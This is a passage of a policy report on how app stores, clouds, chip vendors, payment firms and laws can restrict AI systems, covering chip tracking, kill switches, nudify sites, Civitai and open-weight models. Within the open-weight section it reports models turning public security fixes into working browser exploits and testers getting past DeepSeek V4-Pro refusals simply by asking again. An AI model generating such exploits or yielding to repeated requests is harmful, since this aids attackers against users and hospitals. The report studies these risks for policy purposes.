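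Experts disagree more about how useful the checks would be. Avellar and Grunewald rate their effectiveness as high. In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), CSET also prefers signal timing, backed up by inspections, to the alternatives, but calls its shortcomings significant and underappreciated. CSET expects the system mainly to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. This more cautious view seems right, because the check works well against a careless reseller but poorly against a well-funded one who can extract keys. It would also do little about chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install the necessary software. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 such chips from 2024 and 2025 alone.

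### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool that can do some of this, called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as a free, optional service for companies with many of its chips. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the tool shows customers where their GPUs are around the world, monitors the health of the machines and uses cryptography to check that the chips are genuine and unaltered. Its code is open source, so customers can see what it collects. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a location check based on communication delays between chips and servers that Nvidia runs.

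Nvidia began making the tool compulsory in November 2026. Early that month, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to register with it to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, adds that the resulting records feed into BIS audits and that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

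Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. xAI's Colossus system alone had about that many two years ago, so most of Nvidia's chips must still not be covered. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the new requirement starts, which chips it covers or what will happen to a neocloud that refuses. The tool also relies on signed self-reporting, which works only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on the older H100, so this may be a limit of Nvidia's software more than of the chip.

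The requirement is a small burden for an honest neocloud. A sales manager at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs. But the requirement doesn't cover other buyers. Smuggled chips usually pass through a shell company or distributor in a third country, as Erich Grunewald explained to Transformer. Such a company may never have claimed to be a neocloud.

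A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The second use may require a licence under the remote-access rule, but the chip would still pass every location check.

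A customer list would fill that gap. Nvidia has reportedly demanded such lists from neoclouds, but this is unconfirmed, and Stanciuc, Martin and Voltgrid News do not mention it in their accounts of Nvidia's November announcement. Nvidia said it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide, which would be hard without knowing who its customers' large customers are. If it collects the lists, it will learn which AI developers rent from which clouds, and it could use that knowledge to sell to the developers directly or to favour some clouds when chips are scarce. Neoclouds could avoid most of this by having an independent auditor check the lists and report only the customers who exceed the rule's limit.

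CSET similarly recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks used to locate chips. A chip company such as Nvidia has a conflict of interest when it looks for smuggling of its own products, because it gets paid for a chip wherever the chip ends up.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed that version unanimously in March 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether anyone has diverted them.

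The bill accepts several mechanisms, including the delay-based check, a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's site, and a certificate from an American company, or its subsidiary, that keeps secure control of the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the bill as requiring only one of these and leaving the choice to the Commerce Department, whereas Dorsey says that companies would choose. This matters because exporters would probably favour paperwork.

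Rehman, who writes as an interested reader without legal training, compares the March deadlines with those in the original bill:

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
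| Stronger mechanisms, if the government wants them | Mandatory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the president signed the March text in December 2026, exporters might not need a basic mechanism until December 2027, or a stronger one until December 2030. These are the latest possible dates, and the department could move faster. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company could hide violations before the inspectors arrive. The Super Micro indictment suggests this concern is realistic.

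The bill states that it may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes this clause as an explicit ban, but the words it quotes don't go that far. They leave vendors free to build a kill switch and Congress free to require one later.

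The bill was one of the three chip measures in the annual defence bill discussed in the previous section, and in early December 2026 it was close to passing. Faisal describes the negotiated version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so exporters may still be able to comply without signal timing. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports the bill, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which is about as precise as signal timing can be.

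### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an earlier letter, it and other trade groups had asked for a full technical review before any legislation. They pointed out that many data centres have no connection to outside networks. Other groups warned that tracking would make American chips less competitive.

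Nvidia was apparently less pessimistic in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia staff responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when they discussed the technical details with him. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the staff put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

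Foster's story matters less because Nvidia had already publicly called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out. Two and a half weeks after the interview, the company made its own tool compulsory for neoclouds. It is therefore hard to argue that the checks are infeasible, at least for new chips. A stronger objection is that they are untested, since no one has tried them on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to cheat. Supporters reply that opponents shouldn't block deployment and then cite the lack of it as a reason for delay.

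The bill's other options mostly resolve the objection about disconnected data centres, since an auditor can visit them. Supporters also answer the privacy complaint fairly well. A location check reveals much less than the power and temperature data that operators already collect, and under the bill companies would hold the location data themselves and report only suspected diversion or tampering.

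The effect on sales is harder to predict. Foreign governments might distrust chips that report their location to an American company and buy Huawei's instead. Supporters argue that without checks, the United States will protect itself by refusing to sell to whole regions, which would push those customers away faster. The November rule's new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries supports their argument. A Malaysian company would probably prefer a tracked Nvidia server to none. But the checks would help it only if BIS relaxes licensing for buyers who accept them, and the bill's supporters can't promise that.

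### What a kill switch would require

A location check does not affect what the chip does, so a chip moved to Shenzhen will keep running a chatbot there.

A vendor could build a remote off switch in two basic ways. The simpler is a stop command, which the chip's owner could avoid by disconnecting the chip from the internet. The other is a temporary permit, signed by the vendor or a regulator. The chip would need a new permit every few weeks and would slow down or stop without one. Disconnecting the chip would not get around this, because it would eventually run out of permits.

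Expiring permits require a chip that its owner can't tamper with. The owner must not be able to replace the firmware (the built-in software that would check the permits), reuse an old permit by turning back the clock, or reinstall earlier firmware that doesn't check for permits. Nvidia's H100 has some protection against reinstalling earlier firmware, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges it probably too weak, so a reliable version could require new chips. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

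In most emergencies, a remote off switch for chips would be worse than the controls cloud providers already have. A chip may serve thousands of users, and disabling it would stop all their work, whereas a cloud provider can revoke the one API key that a runaway agent is using. The switch would help mainly when the owner of the hardware won't cooperate, as with smuggled chips or a government that runs a dangerous model in its own data centre. Ansari found no existing control adequate in the government case.

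Remote disabling is dangerous because anyone who held or stole the signing key could shut down hospitals and banks in other countries. When Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, the company switched to an Indian email provider within days. It could not have replaced a data centre full of disabled chips that quickly. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each shutdown would reduce the risk of abuse, but it would also slow shutdowns in an emergency.

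### Nvidia's denial and China's accusation

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its H20 chip. According to Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. It does not seem to have published technical evidence. The timing also suggests other motives, since Washington had just agreed to allow H20 sales again and Beijing was about to discourage companies from buying the chip.

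Nvidia replied within days that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that the company was also responding to American commentators and policymakers who wanted such switches. Nvidia argued that they would give hackers a way in, and that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor.

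A backdoor is hidden access that the owner doesn't know about, whereas every buyer would know about a publicly documented off switch. Nvidia's point about hackers applies to both, because hackers could attack a documented switch too. It applies much less to a location check that only answers challenges and can't change what the chip does.

In 2025 Nvidia also distinguished backdoors from software features "controlled by the user". Fleet Intelligence fitted that description when customers could decline it. Neoclouds outside the United States must now use it, so they have less control, although the tool is no more able to stop a chip than before. Chinese officials will probably say the change confirms their claims about the H20.

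### What a vendor can do to a running service

Without a kill switch, a chip vendor has four ways to pressure a company that already runs a chatbot on its chips. The effects below follow from how the hardware and software normally work.

| What the vendor withholds | Effect on the running chatbot |
|---|---|
| New drivers (the software through which a computer uses the chip) | None at first; later, unfixed security flaws and trouble running newer models |
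| Licences for paid software | Depends on the product; some tools for sharing a GPU between customers slow down without one |
| Repairs and technical support | Gradual loss of capacity as chips fail |
| New chips | None for current users, but the service can't grow |

An installed driver keeps working without Nvidia's permission, and a company can run most open-weight models on free software. Losing access to repairs would also have little effect. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, a service with 1,000 chips would lose four or five a year and still have about 98% of its capacity after five years.

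Withholding new chips is much more powerful, though it works slowly. World AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a company that stopped getting chips would see its share of the total fall by about 70% within a year. It might still serve its existing users quite well, but its competitors would be offering larger models and higher usage limits. A neocloud will therefore probably accept Fleet Intelligence, and perhaps even hand over a customer list, when Nvidia makes the next delivery depend on it.

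Google, by contrast, keeps most of its TPUs in its own data centres and rents them out. It can switch off a customer's TPUs in minutes, but it does so as a cloud provider rather than as a chip vendor.

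## Websites, open-weight models and other routes around the intermediaries

People who lose access through a store, cloud provider or chip vendor can usually look for another route. They can open a website instead of an app, use a smaller or foreign cloud instead of a large American one, or run a downloaded model on their own machine.

A website is the easiest route for users, and DeepSeek's website stayed available in Italy after its app left the app stores. But a website's operator still needs a host, a web address and, if it charges users, a way to take payments.

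Changing clouds takes work from the operator, but users may not notice. Parler needed about five weeks to come back online, while the Israeli intelligence unit reportedly moved its recordings off Azure within days. Any cloud with suitable chips can run an open-weight model, but a cloud needs the developer's permission to offer a private one. A foreign cloud may also be beyond the reach of the government that wanted the cut-off. US export controls still cover its chips, though smugglers have evaded them in some cases.

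A model on the user's own machine avoids the stores and clouds altogether, and the chip vendor has already sold the hardware.

### Undressing websites and the companies that serve them

Undressing tools were on the web long before the app stores began removing them. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a 2025 study for the publication Indicator, Lakatos reviewed 85 websites that sell this service. Based on the sites' source code, Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. According to WIRED's report on the study, the sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and, by a rough estimate, may have been earning up to $36 million a year.

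In 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies online harm, published a later survey, *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*. It found 181 sites with 40.1 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Both figures are double those found less than a year earlier, but ISD may have searched more widely, since the average per site was about 220,000 visitors in both studies. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) is a better guide to the trend. It reports that ten leading sites had 4% more visits in October 2025 than six months earlier, so traffic hardly changed during a period of lawsuits and bad publicity. Advertising probably helped sustain it, since Indicator counted more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools on Meta's services that year.

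These sites depend on several kinds of company whose work an app store mostly handles for developers. A domain registrar sells the web address. A content delivery network keeps copies of a site's pages close to its visitors and absorbs attacks. A certificate issuer confirms the site's identity so that browsers will connect to it securely. The reach figures below come from ISD, and the last column is inferred from how these services normally work.

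| Intermediary | Reach | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Content delivery network | Cloudflare, 58% of sites | The site can stay up but is slower and easier to knock offline |
| Host for the pages visitors see | Vercel, 16% of sites | The site goes down until it moves |
| Domain registrar | Namecheap, 36% of sites | The address stops working and the operator needs a new one |
| Certificate issuer | Google, 58% of sites | Browsers warn visitors away until another issuer steps in |
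| Search engines | 25% of visits to the ten largest sites | New users have more trouble finding the site |

ISD found no sign that these companies know what part they play. It argues that a few of them acting together could disrupt much of the market, but that isolated takedown requests would achieve little because operators could move quickly to other providers. Search engines have limited immediate power, because 52.5% of visits to the ten largest sites were direct. Removing the sites from search results would reduce their visits by at most a quarter at first, and by more later as fewer new users discovered them.

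There are also fewer operators than sites. ISD looked more closely at 28 sites and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that seemed to share an owner, judging by their identical site icons. A registrar that cancels one address may therefore leave the same business running under several others. The registrar would do better to look for all the customer's other addresses.

Intervening through payments is harder than the checkout pages suggest. Some sites display Visa or Mastercard logos, but ISD found that card payments on the sites it examined closely went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so the card companies may not be able to tell what the customer is buying. At least four of the 28 sites also took Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. The stores can therefore handle money for tools they don't allow as apps.

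### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

In May 2025 MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, shut down and said that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened next on three other websites.

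They used a method called synthetic control. For each website's deepfake section, they built a weighted mix of the site's other pornography sections that had followed a similar path before the two events. The later path of this mix estimates what would have happened to the deepfake section without the events.

| Section | Average weekly difference from the estimate |
|---|---|
| 4chan's board for adult requests | 3,294 more posts |
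| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more posts, 111 more new contributors |
| Website B, AI-generated images | 103 more posts, 11 more new contributors |
| Website B, fakes | No clear change |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer posts, but not statistically significant |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

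Users who moved from MrDeepfakes can't account for all of this growth. The site had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that. Some of the rise may have had nothing to do with the closure. The comparison sections contained mostly ordinary pornography, so a better image generator would have increased posting in the deepfake sections but not in the others. Activity on Website A also began to rise in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed, and an outage took 4chan offline for part of April. The study is good evidence that deepfake activity on other sites did not fall, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure made it grow. It also measures posts rather than viewers, so it doesn't rule out that some of MrDeepfakes' audience stopped looking.

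Demand for deepfakes had moved between sites before. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also compare their results with research on a pair of 2018 US laws against sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex advertising closed within weeks, but within months there were more advertisements and more visits to offshore sites.

Restrictions on Grok had a more encouraging result, though there the developer changed the tool itself. ISD found over 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and the start of April 2026 that asked for changes to a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them from late December to 11 January. After xAI tightened its limits in January, there were about 33,000 such posts in February and 15,000 in March. Publicity had also faded by then, and nobody tracked whether these users went elsewhere. But many of them had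 probably asked Grok because it was available right under the photograph, and would not have looked for a specialist site.

### Civitai and its payment processors

People who run models at home usually download them from a model repository, a website where others publish them. Hugging Face hosts models of every kind, while Civitai concentrates on images and video. Many of Civitai's files are small add-ons, trained on a few pictures, that let a general image model reproduce a style, a character or a real person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found 33,804 made to imitate real people.

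For years, Civitai mainly moderated what visitors could see. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) explains that its policy covered the example images on a model's page but did not forbid models of identifiable people who had never consented. Civitai was reluctant to restrict the models themselves. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that when an artist complained about a model that copied his style, Civitai's staff replied that the models would stay up and that they would run a contest for more of them.

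In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the AI site Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people from earning money from images of real people and made such images harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes did not satisfy its card processor. Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would stop on Friday, May 23, and added in an update that the processor had left a day early.

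Civitai then banned all models of real people. It called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", as quoted in 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, and cited new laws in the US and Europe. Many users moved to a rival, Tensor.Art, which announced its own restrictions in July under similar pressure. Moving to another repository therefore does little to avoid a payment rule if the new repository's operator also wants to accept cards.

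In October 2025 Civitai split its business, relaunching Civitai Green as a separate site for work-safe images that took card payments. The main site kept its sexual content and described itself as "freedom-first" (Civitai (2025)). Pressure from card companies had made Civitai remove models of real people, which years of complaints had failed to do, but it did not end the site's trade in other explicit material. Such pressure also affects work that harms nobody, as 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* argues about the card companies' campaign against sexual content on Itch.io, a site for independent games.

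### Where the removed models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before removing them, and users had already begun to organise an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, about 15% of the 33,804 in the earlier survey. Other copies presumably survive on people's own computers, where repository operators cannot delete them.

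In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight repositories, covering the period up to May 2026, and found 23,947 models that their makers advertised for purposes that at least one major repository prohibits or restricts. The day after Civitai's April rule change, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. Of the 8,318 models they found in that archive, 997 (12%) were no longer on Civitai but were still available through it.

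Not all of those 997 are deepfake models, because the study defines harm broadly. Of all the models it found, 38% involved copyrighted characters. Only 935 of the 23,947 imitated real people, far fewer than the 33,804 counted earlier. The difference suggests that the ban made such models harder to find, but the two studies searched differently, and a keyword search would miss a model titled with only a person's name.

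The archive also has a chokepoint. It links to files on other sites, and its copies on Hugging Face came from only 424 accounts, so Hugging Face could disrupt much of this distribution by reviewing a few hundred users. However, Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, and 80% of the repositories that held these files had a blank description or none, so few people would know what to report. Wang and colleagues suggest that model-hosting sites share digital fingerprints of the models they remove. These would identify an exact copy under any name, but even a small change to the file would produce a new fingerprint.

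Some of the models also end up back in data centres. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of them offered by two companies that run models for paying customers, who then don't need a powerful computer of their own. Those companies could refuse to run a model that a repository has banned.

### What open-weight models can do

The best open-weight language models are now good enough for much of the work that people pay to do with closed models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say this of two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, for coding and agentic tasks. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many tests. The gap had been three months in October 2025, so it was not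 closing.

Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are similar or a little longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, at six to seven months.

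These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. The comparisons also leave out unreleased closed models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

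A model can be dangerous even if it is less capable than the best ones. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Safeguards did little to restrain the open models that AISI tested. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again a few times.

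The hardware a model needs depends first on its size:

memory needed ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Tunguz (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 18 of them, not counting memory for the text it is processing. Eighteen H100s are too many for a home, but a company can easily rent them, and the number is far below the roughly 760 at which the November export rule begins to apply.

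A top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, more than enough for a compressed model of around 30 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one such card, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests. Many image models need even less memory, so a person making deepfakes at home gives up less by avoiding the cloud than a person running a hacking agent.

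### Whether open weights make the intermediaries obsolete

Ansari cites an argument that capable open-weight models make control through computing chokepoints partly obsolete, because a few large cloud providers no longer decide who can run a good model. The people with the worst intentions have the most reason to download such a model and remove its safeguards. Intermediaries may then spend their effort checking customers who would have obeyed the rules anyway, and the checks will cost those customers money and reduce their privacy.

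Defenders of the intermediaries accept that some people will always get around them, but point out that most users are not determined. Each extra step, such as finding a repository, buying a graphics card or paying in cryptocurrency, makes some of them give up. However, a takedown can reduce the number of users by more than it reduces harm. As an invented example, suppose a website with 900 casual users and 100 determined ones loses its host, and 60% of the casual users and 5% of the determined ones give up. The takedown stops 545 of the 1,000 users. But if the determined users were making half of the harmful images, the number of images falls by only about a third (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325).

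Scale also limits how far operators can avoid the intermediaries. A home computer can serve its owner and perhaps a few friends. The 10,000 agents in the earlier cloud example needed about 1,000 H100s, and computing on that scale is scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. An operator who wants millions of users therefore has to deal with a data centre, and usually with a payment company too.

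The objection is most convincing for harms that need only one capable person and one copy of a model, such as breaking into a hospital's network. It also applies to a man determined to make deepfakes of a former partner, and to governments with their own data centres. The defence fits harms that depend on convenience or large numbers, such as companion chatbots that have sexual conversations with children, or scams that need thousands of agents at once. Undressing tools belong partly to both groups. A teenager who would try a free app on a classmate's photograph may never install an image model, but one person who does can still hurt many people.

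Open weights also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. The AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Intermediaries can do little to help the hospital once the gang has its own copy of a model. The hospital has some time to prepare because open models lag behind closed ones, by only four to seven months on AISI's figures.

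## Legal powers over intermediaries and the safeguards attached to them

A government can ask any app store or cloud provider to cut off an AI system, but it needs a law to compel them to do so. Some laws let an official or a court order a particular restriction. Others, such as the California law behind San Francisco's letters, penalise a company for supplying a forbidden service and let the company decide when to stop. Export licensing applies earlier, by controlling who gets the chips.

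| Law | Who can act | Against whom | What they must show | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Developers of general-purpose models | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | EU courts |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | National courts and authorities | App stores, hosts and other online services | That specific content is illegal | Courts |
| UK Online Safety Act | A court, at the regulator's request | Payment and advertising firms, search engines, app stores, internet providers | A breach of the Act and a risk of harm | Higher courts |
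| US Take It Down Act | The person in the image; the Federal Trade Commission enforces | Platforms where users share content | A signed, good-faith request | None in the Act for the uploader |
| California's deepfake law | Victims and public prosecutors, in court | Anyone who helps an undressing service operate | Knowledge or recklessness | Higher courts |
| Texas's app store law | The state attorney general, in court | App stores and developers | A missing age check, consent or rating | Higher courts |
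| US law on TikTok | The US attorney general, in court | App stores and hosting firms | That they served a banned app | Higher courts |

### Withdrawing a model or an app in the EU

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, since 2 August 2026. *Article 93* (in the Commission's consolidated text) allows it to "request" that a developer comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such a request is much closer to an order than the word suggests, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

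The European Commission can first gather evidence. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can demand documents, but must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline. Under Article 92, it can test a model through an API or inspect the source code, with help from independent experts. It must normally hear the developer before acting. It may also open a "structured dialogue" and make the developer's promises binding, which would probably settle most cases before anyone withdrew a model.

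According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, only the Commission can enforce these rules, while national authorities handle most other cases under the Act. One decision therefore applies in all 27 EU countries. But Article 93 applies only to developers, so if a foreign developer with nothing to lose in Europe ignored the Commission, the Commission could not use the article to order Apple to remove the app or Amazon to stop running the model. A recall also could not retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

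The EU AI Act puts some duties on distributors, which are companies, other than the maker or importer, that make an AI system available in the EU. A distributor must check that a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, carries the required marking and instructions. It must stop supplying the system if it has reason to think it breaks the rules. National authorities can also order distributors to withdraw a system that presents a risk. An app store might count as a distributor. However, a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, and the EU has postponed most of the high-risk duties until at least December 2027.

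The DSA sets out what a removal order made under another law must contain: the legal basis, the reasons, the exact location of the content, the territory covered and the ways to challenge it. It creates no general power to order removals itself. The company that receives the order must tell the affected customer. If a store or host acts on its own rules or on a notice, like the one Berlin's data protection commissioner sent about DeepSeek, it must also give the customer reasons.

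App stores must accept complaints about such decisions for at least six months, involve a person in deciding them, and promptly reverse mistakes. These duties apply to platforms that spread content to the public, and most cloud services don't do that. A developer whose cloud account is suspended therefore has weaker rights under the DSA than one whose app is removed from a store, although the suspension can do far more damage.

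National courts can block a service that keeps breaking the DSA. Irish law is especially relevant because Apple and Google run their European stores from Ireland. Under Ireland's *Digital Services Act 2024* (Law Reform Commission, 2024), the media regulator can seek a blocking order only after a service has ignored a formal notice and the breach continues. A related power in the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (Law Reform Commission, 2009) explicitly covers app stores and includes blocking downloads.

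### Court orders in Britain

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets the regulator, Ofcom, act through a service's suppliers when the service won't comply. Ofcom can ask a court for a service restriction order against companies that provide "ancillary services", such as payments, advertising and search results. The court must find the order proportionate to the risk of harm and consider the rights of the service, the suppliers and British users.

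A stronger measure, the access restriction order, can require internet providers and app stores to impede access. It also seems to cover content delivery networks, since the definition includes any facility whose provider can withdraw it to impede access. Under section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom must show that a service restriction order did not prevent significant harm, or probably would not. Section 147 allows interim orders while a breach is still only likely.

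This sequence makes the least disruptive step the normal one. It also gives a regulator the backing of a court, which the three US senators lacked when they asked Apple and Google to remove Grok in a letter the stores were free to ignore. The Act's main weakness for AI is its original scope. Parliament wrote it for services where users share content, for search engines and for pornography sites, so a companion chatbot that only talks to its own user could fall outside it.

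### American laws on sexual deepfakes

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. To make a valid request, the person in the image has to identify it and sign a statement that they did not consent to its publication. The Act does not require the platform to tell the uploader or hear an appeal, and a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable for doing so.

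Speed matters because copies of an image can spread within hours. The objection is that a politician or company could use false requests to remove lawful pictures, and a platform has little reason to resist. The duty covers images, not the tools used to make them. An undressing app that shows the result only to the person who asked for it is probably not a covered platform, and the Act does not require an app store or cloud provider to drop it.

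A California law aimed at suppliers, in effect since January 2026, makes people liable if they knowingly help or recklessly abet an undressing service. The law presumes that a supplier knew if it keeps supplying the service for 30 days after receiving sufficient evidence. Public prosecutors can seek up to $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

The law's definition covers services whose primary purpose is to make sexual deepfakes. This excludes Photoshop, but it would also exclude many of the face-swapping apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested, since their developers can point to harmless uses. Stores and clouds may also argue that Section 230, a federal law, shields them from liability for what others publish. No court has yet decided either question in a case against an app store.

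### Age checks at the store

Texas passed its App Store Accountability Act in May 2025. According to the Texas Tribune, the law requires app stores to check every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must also rate their apps for four age groups. Utah and Louisiana have passed similar laws.

The law has moved through the courts quickly:

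| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2025 | A federal district judge blocks it, nine days before its start date |
| 4 June 2026 | The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains why Texas may enforce it during the appeal |
| 6 July 2026 | The Supreme Court declines to intervene |
| 4 August 2026 | The Fifth Circuit hears the appeal itself |

The judge blocked the Texas law partly because it was vague, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Judge Enjoins Enforcement of Texas App Store Age Verification Law* (2025). He applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. In the Fifth Circuit's *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), two of the three judges thought this was probably the wrong standard. They reasoned that an app listing proposes a sale, even if the app is free, because users give their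 data in exchange. Texas therefore needed only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its aim of protecting children. The third judge agreed to let the law take effect but did not join this reasoning.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that brought one of the two cases, argued in its *Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026) that the law burdens access to "an unprecedented amount of protected speech". ITIF's *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) argued that the appeals court's reasoning would turn much of the internet into commercial speech. In *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* (2026), the law professor Goldman called the opinion too brief and weak on the facts.

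The critics are right that a book keeps its full protection even though selling it is also a transaction. The court answered that ordinary sales rules still apply to protected works. That is plainly true of a sales tax, but requiring identification before someone can get any book or app is a much less ordinary rule. At the August hearing, the judges discussed whether an app store is more like a bookshop or a shopping mall and seemed inclined to send the case back to the district judge, according to *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (Swift, 2026). No ruling seems to have followed. The July order, reported in ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026), leaves the law in force for now but doesn't settle whether it is constitutional.

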